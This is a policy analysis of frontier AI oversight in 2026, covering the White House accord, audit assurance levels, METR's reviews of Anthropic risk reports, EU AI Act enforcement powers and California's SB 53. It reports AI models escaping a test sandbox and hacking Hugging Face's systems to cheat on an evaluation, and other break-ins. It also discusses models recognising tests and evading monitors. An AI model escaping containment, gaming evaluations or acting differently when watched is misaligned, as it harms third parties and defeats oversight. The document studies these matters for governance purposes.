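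Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and would benefit if companies had to hire accredited auditors. The accounting firm EY has a similar interest. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Duggan, 2026), an article by an EY partner, encourages boards to oversee AI more actively, and boards that do so are likely to buy more advice and audits. Such firms have good reason to favour accreditation, which tends to suit established companies better than small research groups. Still, Desai's description of the gaps is accurate. She also accepts that experience in assurance does not by itself qualify a firm to judge how a model behaves.

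Think tanks have divided mainly over whether self-regulation is a good idea at all. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), written for Brookings by a former chairman of the US communications regulator, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as in many ways a positive step and a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but finds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

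Wheeler's objection is hard to answer from the accord's text, since each company chooses its auditor and agrees the audit's scope with it. Londono's more favourable view could still prove right if the signers agree on real standards and let auditors apply them. The accord also suggests that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

### What a frontier AI audit would involve

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and colleagues published eight months before the accord, contains much of what the accord leaves out. In a frontier AI audit, as they define it, a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Most outside assessments of AI companies lack this access and rely on public information and products.

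The standards include the company's own policies, the regulations that apply to it and industry best practice. An auditor who used all three could fail a weak control even if it worked as the company intended.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. They say audits should together examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, its internal use of models and how it makes decisions about safety. The accord's first layer covers misuse and unintended behaviour, but the accord lets the company set the auditor's scope.

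Readers also need to know how far to trust an audit's conclusions, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor needs more access and relies less on the company's unverified statements.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can establish | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information that the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
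| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | Risks across the company, as well as in one system | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, and a review of all relevant systems and processes | Company-wide risks, with greater confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The fewest assumptions of all | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

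This access includes a model's internals, how the company trained it and divides computing power among projects, records of decisions, and interviews with staff. An AAL-1 audit might need only some of these. An AAL-4 auditor would also have to be sure that the records were genuine and complete, which is why Brundage and colleagues call for more research before anyone attempts an audit at that level.

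The accord does not specify a level, so an AAL-1 audit would satisfy it. Even if all six companies wanted a higher level, no auditor they hire this winter could rule out deliberate deception. The auditors' findings will therefore depend partly on the companies' honesty.

Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting trade secrets by showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest that AI tools could summarise material too sensitive to share directly. The auditor would then have to trust the tool, which would be difficult if it were the company's own model and the audit concerned whether that model can be trusted.

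An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. They propose examining matters that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, in depth at intervals, reviewing major changes when they happen, and monitoring settings continuously. The accord requires the hiring of an auditor but does not say how often the auditor must return.

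Several of the paper's 45 or so authors have interests too, because they work for organisations that carry out evaluations or could sell audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. These organisations would gain if every frontier developer had to be audited. This does not make the proposals wrong, and some of them would subject auditors themselves to tougher checks.

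### Auditors paid by the company they audit

The hardest problem with hiring one's own auditor is financial dependence. Auditors who rely on a client's fees may hesitate to report unwelcome findings, and the client can look for a more accommodating firm next time. Financial auditing has long had the same problem, because companies pay for those audits too.

Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with the company. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for the least demanding auditor. People would have to wait before moving between AI companies and audit firms, so that auditors would have less reason to please a future employer. The company could correct factual errors in a draft report but not influence its conclusions.

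These measures reduce the pressure but don't remove it, because the company still pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. One would be the common fund that the Brennan Center suggested for election pledges. Another would be to give insurers a larger role. An insurer that covers a developer's losses will lose money if an audit is too lenient, so it has a reason to want an accurate one. But this only works for harms that the insurer would have to pay for. It gives no protection against a catastrophe too large for the insurer to pay for, and insurers might exclude AI risks altogether. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly whether to allow such exclusions.

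It also proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The AI version would be a non-profit whose standards needed government approval. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, so a firm that was too lenient with one client would risk losing all the others.

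The contrast with financial auditing may soon become more visible. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz 2026) notes that Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator in October 2026 to sell shares. American law requires an independent accounting firm, registered with the oversight board, to audit the accounts in such a filing. No comparable body supervises whoever checks a company's claims about the safety of its models.

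The accord's board committee offers some protection, because the executives whose work is under review have less influence over an auditor who reports to independent directors. In listed American companies, a committee of independent directors also appoints the financial auditor and sets its pay. The December deadlines require each company to hire an auditor but do not specify who in the company chooses it. A signer could strengthen its audit considerably by letting the committee choose.

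### METR's review of a single document

METR's recent work at Anthropic is the best evidence so far of what an outside reviewer can establish, though it began before the accord and is not an audit under it. The work concerns the August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which the company argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models was low. One long section dealt with misalignment in high-stakes settings, the danger that a model doing important work pursues aims its developers did not intend.

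Anthropic based its case on eight claims. It argued that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities that they could use covertly, and that the misalignment it already knew about was unlikely to do much harm. It thought it very unlikely that it had failed to detect severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general, and it judged the expected harm to be low if such misalignment appeared only in certain circumstances. It argued that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage in most cases. It also claimed that it had considered the right threats and that there was little risk of anyone deliberately engineering a misaligned model.

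An auditor can examine the reasoning in such an argument as well as the evidence behind it. For example, Anthropic supported the claim about undetected general misalignment with four lines of evidence: experience with its earlier models, experiments with training methods designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it had trained the current models, and its tests of them. It said each line of evidence showed that such misalignment was "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but concluded overall that it was "very unlikely".

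Combining evidence in this way is legitimate if the four lines of evidence can fail independently, but they may not be independent. If models behave well only when they recognise a test, both the tests of current models and the good record of earlier ones are less reliable. Anthropic listed among the limitations of its case that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. During the company's review, METR made some minor changes in response to comments but did not change its conclusions.

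Reviewers who have only a company's own document can find gaps in its argument, but they cannot confirm that the monitoring and tests worked as described.

It also matters which of Anthropic's claims is the main support for the conclusion that risk is low. If the risk is low because of strong safeguards, the same safeguards might also work for the next model. If it is low because the models are not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that reassurance no longer applies once Anthropic trains one that is. By the standard Brundage and colleagues propose, a finding of low risk on that ground should then lapse, even if Anthropic has kept every promise in its safety framework.

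METR worked from the internal version of the report, while the public can read only a redacted one. If a company's redactions hid weaknesses in its monitoring, for example, even a careful reader of the published version would be too optimistic.

The same uncertainty affects every study that scores companies on what they publish, including studies of the White House and Seoul commitments. The score may be too low if a company publishes little, or too high if it publishes selectively, even when everything it publishes is true.

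Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR the internal version and for leaving the review unredacted, although it could have blocked publication. Such a veto is still a problem, because if another company used one, the public might never learn that a review had taken place. Published reviews would then be skewed towards favourable ones, and readers could not tell by how much.

### From one document to a desk in the office

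METR's terms soon improved. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has, along with company computers and workspace (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

A second METR review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed in November. It covered the danger that AI could automate AI research and speed it up beyond human control. Anthropic gave METR the private version of its report and extensive other non-public data. The table compares the two reviews.

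| | October review | November review |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Automated AI research |
| Material | The internal risk report only | The private report and extensive other non-public data |
| Anthropic's control over publication | Could veto the review or redact any part | Could redact non-public information |
| What METR could disclose about redactions | It reported that there were none | Whether Anthropic had made any, and whether findings depended significantly on the redacted material |

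In the November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a threshold marks a level of ability that a model should reach before the danger becomes serious, so that the company has time to prepare. Safety frameworks depend on these thresholds, and companies normally decide for themselves whether a model has reached one. With more data, METR was able to question Anthropic's decision.

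METR said only that it was plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. Even with unusually good access, it could not be certain, partly because a threshold for speeding up research is hard to measure. Anthropic had also revised its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report. A company may have good reason to do this, but an auditor who checks only against the current version could miss that the result would have been different under an older one.

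By working inside the company, METR might be able to answer questions that neither review of the risk report was designed to settle, such as whether safety tests finished before staff began using a model, or whether the person who approved the model's release had seen the results. Whether it can will depend on how many of the relevant records the six reviewers can see in practice.

Reviewers who share an office with the people they assess may also come to adopt their views. Financial regulators have had the same worry about inspectors who spend years at one bank. Rotating staff would help, though each new reviewer would have to learn the company's systems. METR's access also depends on Anthropic's consent, so Anthropic could withdraw that access if it were unhappy with a report, though this would be embarrassing now that it has announced the arrangement.

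### Extending audits to every signer

If each of the six signers took on a team the size of METR's at Anthropic, they would together need 36 people with a rare combination of skills by the end of December. The accord lets companies avoid this difficulty because each needs to hire only an "auditor or evaluator", not both. No type of firm that Homewood and colleagues rated was strong in both AI and compliance reviews.

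Brundage and colleagues propose easing the shortage partly by dividing up the work. An accreditation scheme could certify firms for particular specialities, and firms could work together or subcontract work they do not understand. Automating routine checks would leave scarce experts more time for questions that require judgement. Desai mentions an early attempt to combine skills. The American accountants' institute and the AI Underwriting Company pair an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. These solutions will take time to reach frontier developers, and a deadline at the end of December gives companies a reason to hire whoever is available.

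Audits with a narrow scope are easier to defend. METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's risk report at a time, and neither section dealt with the company's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. But METR stated its scope and access at the top of the October review, so a careful reader would not mistake it for an approval of the whole company. Brundage and colleagues accept that single audits will often concentrate on one area, as long as the audits together cover everything. Someone has to track what no audit has covered, and under the accord the board committee is best placed to do it.

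Secrecy is harder to deal with because it is sometimes justified. A full account of how a company monitors its models would help anyone trying to evade the monitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a summary or a redacted report and give the full version to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to a regulator. METR's right to disclose whether its findings depend on redacted material is also useful, because readers can then learn when they have to take a conclusion on trust. The accord requires none of this, so a signer whose auditor found serious problems could keep the whole report inside the company.

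The US government could probably fill many of these gaps without a new law, because it buys from AI companies. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits from the AI companies they buy from, with the strictest terms for uses such as defence and health. A contract could specify who counts as an independent auditor, which level of assurance the audit must reach, when it must finish and who receives the report. A company that failed to provide the audit could lose the contract. So far the administration has preferred an approach that Basu (2026) summed up as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the day after the signing.

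## The EU Code of Practice and the AI Office: a voluntary code backed by law

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already signed the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice when they signed the White House accord in September 2026. Unlike the accord, the code is backed by law. A company can decline to sign the code, but it must still meet the legal duties that the code covers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to investigate and fine companies that fail to meet those duties.

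The duties come from the EU's AI Act. Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into many products. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

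Article 55 adds duties for the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. Their providers must evaluate them, report serious incidents, protect the models against attack, and assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harms such as chemical and biological incidents, hacking, manipulation and loss of human control. These duties already apply to models released since August 2025, while providers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply, as the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor explains.

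### What signing changes

Article 55 sets a high-level duty without specifying how thoroughly a company must assess a risk or how good its security must be. The code supplies much of this detail. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last covers only models with systemic risk. Companies that sign this chapter agree to write a safety framework and to report on each such model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies.

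Unlike a technical standard, the code doesn't create a presumption of conformity, so the AI Office could still find that a signer had breached the Act. A company that doesn't sign has to explain why its own way of complying is good enough.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta refused to sign. X, whose models come from xAI, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

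Companies are not fined for refusing to sign the code, but they may face more scrutiny. In its guidelines, the Commission promises signers increased trust and warns other companies to expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Focusing on companies that haven't signed is a sensible use of limited staff if signers follow the code. But several companies that signed the Seoul commitments never published the framework they had promised, so a signature is weak evidence of compliance. If signing leads to fewer requests, it may also appeal to companies that want to conceal problems.

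### From a question to a fine

In a published answer about enforcement, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and says the office may use its formal powers when the dialogues are not sufficient. The office had held such dialogues for a year before those powers took effect.

The Commission's first formal power is to demand information. Under Article 91, it can request the documents the Act requires a provider to draw up, and anything else it needs to assess compliance. In principle, that includes the dated test records that nobody had a right to see in the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Commission must state the purpose and deadline of each request and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's answer is still a self-report, but the company can now be fined if it is false. The companies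 that answered the Brennan Center's letters about election pledges did not risk a fine.

If a provider's answers don't establish whether it complies, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The Office can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its panel of scientific advisers. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Commission can request access to the model through an API (a connection that lets software query it) or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

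Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with Article 53, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A regulator without the staff to evaluate a model would therefore struggle to make the provider reduce the model's risks.

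If a provider in talks with the AI Office offers to reduce a systemic risk, Article 93 also allows the Commission to make that commitment binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies settle cases by promising to change their behaviour. None of the voluntary commitments discussed so far could become binding in this way. But a binding commitment still has to be precise, because the Commission would find it hard to enforce a promise of "appropriate" security after closing its case.

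Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024. Three per cent of that is $10.5 billion, or roughly €9.7 billion at that year's average exchange rate, which fits Christoph's estimate of more than €9 billion. A fine in 2026 would be based on 2025 revenue, which was higher.

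The €15 million alternative sets the maximum fine for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with an annual turnover of €50 million could be fined up to 30% of it, ten times the proportion that Alphabet could face.

Article 101 does not contain the lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover, that Christoph also mentions for companies that refuse to provide information or access. With such a tier, a company with a serious breach to conceal might find it cheaper to refuse to answer.

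### How an evaluation would work

Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets the detailed rules for evaluations and fines. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

When the Commission requests access, its decision must specify the technical means, the components it wants to examine and the deadline. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with it. It can also ask for every level of access the company gives its own employees. METR has close to this level of access at Anthropic, but Anthropic can withdraw it.

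The Commission can set minimum standards for the speed and capacity of the connection, so a company could not obstruct a large evaluation with a slow connection. Testers can use the provider's infrastructure, so the AI Office also needs less computing power than if it had to run every model itself.

The Commission can also order a provider to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, which keeps the provider from collecting the test questions and training its next model on them. Switching off the logs does not stop the model from recognising a test. It also leaves the provider without its own record of what outsiders did with the model, its most valuable property, so the testers need very good security. Even specialists can get this wrong, as in the British institute's accident in July, when a model it was testing attacked real people.

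The regulation is much more specific about independence than the White House accord. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the two have had a contract in at least the previous 12 months. The expert must declare any interests and have adequate security. The provider can object to the Commission's choice.

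The Commission must take into account an evaluator's recent contract with a provider, but the regulation does not make such a contract an automatic bar. The Commission will probably need this discretion, because the firms with the most experience of testing frontier models gained much of it by working with the companies that make them. A strict rule would exclude many of the best evaluators, while a lax one would bring back the conflicts of interest that worry critics of the accord.

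Staff interviews are a weak point in the Commission's powers. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview companies' employees, but neither Articles 91 to 93 nor the implementing regulation mentions interviews.

The Commission can use its investigative powers before it opens the formal proceedings through which it can impose a fine. In urgent cases, it can also order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage, and the Commission must find, on first examination, that the company appears to have broken the law.

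A company facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission has five years after the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step in an investigation, including a request for information, restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. If a company challenges a decision at the EU's Court of Justice, the period pauses until the case ends.

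### How many people do the work

Reports of the AI Office's size range from 36 people to more than 140, mainly because they count different things. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes the unit that evaluates models. McNeil reported that the office was adding 38 people, who would begin monitoring AI companies. A breakdown that Soares obtained from a Commission official resolves most of the confusion.

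| Reported figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 34 | The regulation and compliance team, in July 2026 |
| 36 | The unit that evaluates models, which is probably the AI safety team |
| 38 | The AI safety team, in July 2026 |
| 38 more | Posts that the Commission has proposed, subject to the EU's 2027 budget |
| Over 125 | The whole office, probably at an earlier date |
| 145 | The whole office, in July 2026, in six teams |

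The 38 additional people were therefore not a team ready to start in August, and the AI safety team is the same size by coincidence. In a reply to the European Parliament, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, put the safety unit at over 40, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. People joining or leaving could account for the small difference.

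The two teams closest to this work together have 72 people, about half of the office. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If the Commission gets all 38 new posts and assigns them all to those two teams, they will have 110 people, 50 short of that minimum. The comparison is rough because some of the 72 have other work, and staff elsewhere in the office may help with supervision.

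The office's responsibilities are also growing. It now enforces the Act's bans and transparency rules for AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and for systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which graded the Seoul frameworks, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement and that they should focus on the few companies with the most capable models. This is good advice, but it means smaller providers may go unchecked for a long time.

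Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Virkkunen's reply. The office was still recruiting a lead scientific adviser in early 2025, and has since appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford. The British institute has no power to compel, but it still has far more people to test models than the safety unit does, with more than 100 technical staff.

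Outside experts can make up part of the shortfall. The Scientific Panel's 60 independent members can alert the AI Office to systemic risks, ask the European Commission to request information for them and carry out evaluations themselves. The Commission has also invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, with part of the contract for testing AI agents. But Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. Private companies also want to hire them, and the six signers of the White House accord must hire auditors or evaluators by the end of December.

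### Models that nobody declares

A provider must notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models. Like most duties to declare, this works well for companies that intend to obey it. To catch the others, the AI Office has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build products on somebody else's model. Individuals can complain about AI systems that the office supervises. (The EU's database of high-risk AI systems, and the national authorities that deal with most of those systems, are a separate matter.)

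These channels depend on somebody outside the AI Office noticing a problem and deciding to report it. An employee might know about an unannounced training run, but a customer would not. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three organisations, including Pour Demain, make a related criticism. They argue that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission can already ask a company for records of its computing power, but the organisations' point is that somebody must also be able to tell whether those records are true.

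### Access before and after August

A dispute in the spring of 2026 shows how little the AI Office could do without formal powers. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model. Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026) reported that the Commission had by then held four or five meetings with Anthropic without discussing access to its models. European officials particularly wanted to examine Anthropic's Mythos because of its hacking ability. A spokesman said the Commission would ensure it got access, if needed, once its powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic did voluntarily offer Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission.

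### The break-ins of summer 2026

The new law faced a more serious test in July, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a secure test environment. The models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into the live systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Stan reports that they did this to cheat on the evaluation they were taking.

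The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed later that month happened because its models had internet access by mistake, whereas OpenAI's models had broken through a barrier. An investigator would want to ask OpenAI why the barrier failed, and Anthropic why nobody had checked that a barrier was in place.

Officials said both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to a report carried by Euronext. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The officials are better placed to know what the Commission had heard, though members of parliament may well have found out from the blog.

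OpenAI published a fuller account on 26 August. Huxiu's legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) cites security experts who found that staff had noticed unusual communications during tests in May but let training continue. If so, some of the most important evidence would be in internal messages and logs from that month. OpenAI can choose which of those records to publish, but the Commission can request the rest under Article 91.

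### The first requests

The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Other accounts use later dates because officials confirmed the requests several times. Virkkunen told Euractiv about them on 26 August and posted about them on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29 August, the date Huxiu uses. The Commission discussed them with reporters on 1 September, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

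*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports a spokesman's statement that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Not all of them had to answer questions about catastrophic risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that the copyright questions went to more than 30 companies and the safety questions only to some developers of the most advanced models. Mätzler similarly reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The Commission has not said how many companies were in that smaller group, and it named none of the recipients.

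The safety questions, as Virkkunen described them to Euractiv, covered:

- cybersecurity and physical protection, to stop people or AI from stealing a model;
- how much access developers give to outside evaluators;
- what developers do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

These are close to the subjects of the 2023 White House commitments. Wang and colleagues could score the security of model weights only from what companies had published, but the Commission can now ask companies about it in confidence. It will still need people who can judge the answers, since a company can describe its security accurately and still have a gap it doesn't know about.

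The copyright questions went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries. Publication was easier to check, because anyone can see whether a summary exists.

Virkkunen said the Commission had not sent the safety questions to every provider because it had been in close dialogue with some of them for months. Companies that cooperate may therefore face fewer formal demands, which gives them a reason to do so. But answers given in a dialogue may not carry the same risk of a fine as answers to a formal request.

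Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, the Commission can send a second request if a company ignores the first, and the company can be fined if it still does not respond. A company can therefore delay for some time before it risks a fine.

### The follow-up to OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the break-ins. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Act's drafters intended this sequence, and a body without legal powers could not have compelled the companies to provide more.

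By late November the Commission had asked for more information. According to Uuk's newsletter, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Even an honest count can be too low; Anthropic's first search, for example, missed a case.

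Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described these enquiries in October as an investigation, although no formal proceedings had begun. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

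The Commission can already request information and evaluate models, so opening proceedings would add little to its power to gather evidence. It would signal that a fine is possible, though probably still a long way off. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, within months of that law's main duties taking effect in 2023, but Christoph recalls that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

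The Commission also has political reasons for caution. Soares reports that when it announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". But researchers and civil society groups had urged the Commission to use its powers over AI "with confidence and resolve". Touzet, whose organisation was behind that appeal, expects the first three to six months of enforcement, a period that ends in early February at the latest, to set the tone for years.

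### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

Some lawyers doubt that the Commission can punish either company for the break-ins, because they happened during tests and the AI Act contains exemptions for research.

Huxiu's commentary bases the companies' case on three definitions in the Act. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A provider is someone who places a model on the market. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Together, these suggest that before release there is no regulated model or provider, so nobody yet has a duty to evaluate the model, secure it or report its accidents. The commentary describes this as a structural gap that arose because lawmakers had finished models in mind.

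Other parts of the Act support this reading. gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024) quotes a recital (an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret a law) that excludes models used before release "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping activities". Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The break-ins did reach the real world, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, so an accidental escape probably does not qualify.

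The exemption serves a good purpose because researchers need to try things that might not work, and many experimental models never become products. If every experiment triggered the full set of duties, universities and small companies would suffer most. Lawmakers chose to regulate products, and because the law carries such large fines, a court may be reluctant to let the Commission extend it further.

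On the other side, people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Stanciuc's account does not explain why. A possible argument is that companies that sell advanced models must assess the risks of those models, largely do so by testing them, and have run the assessment badly if a test lets a model attack strangers. The breach would then concern how a company meets its duties for the models it sells, so the Commission would not have to show that the Act covers every experimental model.

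Much then depends on which models took part. Stan describes one of OpenAI's two models as its flagship, while Huxiu treats the models that escaped as unreleased. An exemption for models that have not reached the EU market would be hard to apply to one already on it, even though the test took place in a laboratory. If a company released the model later, the same recital says that the Act's obligations apply from then on. The company would have to account for what it had learned from the escape when assessing the model's risks. The exemption is most convincing for a model that the company never released. Dated version records should show whether and when each model was released.

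The Commission can also point out that the Act does not ignore models in development, since companies must notify the Commission while they are still developing an advanced model. The companies could weaken this argument by replying that lawmakers knew how to write a duty that starts before release and did so only for notification.

On the wording alone, the companies seem to have the better case for models that were never released, and the Commission seems to have the stronger one for models that were on sale at the time or soon afterwards. The Commission's position also fits the purpose of the Act better, because a developer's most capable model is often unreleased and may have its safeguards switched off for testing. It would be odd for a law about large-scale harm to cover that model only after the company had made it safe enough to sell.

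If the Commission fines OpenAI or Anthropic, the Court of Justice may have to decide the dispute. The Commission has still been able to gather evidence, because both companies have replied to its requests.

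## California and New York: making a company's own safety framework enforceable

The EU's AI Act sets broad safety duties and leaves a regulator to work out what they require. California sets almost no safety standards of its own. Instead, it requires each large developer to publish a safety framework, and can penalise the company for breaking that framework or misdescribing its compliance. New York has largely copied this approach. In Schuett and colleagues' motorway example, each driver would post a personal speed limit and the police would enforce it.

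Making a company's own safety framework enforceable gives part of the Seoul commitments legal force. Under those commitments, nobody could rule on whether a company had breached its framework, but California's Attorney General can now take the company to court for doing so. The method's weakness is that a company can easily comply with an undemanding framework.

California settled on this approach after a stricter bill failed. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and created a board to oversee developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and convened a group of experts, whose advice shaped a narrower law focused on transparency, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025).

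### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

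The law addresses catastrophic risks, in which a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A large developer's framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for such risks, reduces them, uses outside evaluators, protects model weights and manages its internal use of models, among other things. But the law sets no minimum standard for any of these, so a company could apparently meet the requirement on outside evaluators by explaining that it seldom uses them.

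| What the developer must produce | Who must do it | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Review every year; publish important changes, with reasons, within 30 days | The public, with redactions |
| Transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers; large ones add their risk assessments | Before release or at the same time | The public, with redactions |
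| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

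Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card appeared three weeks after the model's release. SB 53's deadline for transparency reports would have settled the resulting dispute, because the law makes no exception for public releases that a company calls experimental.

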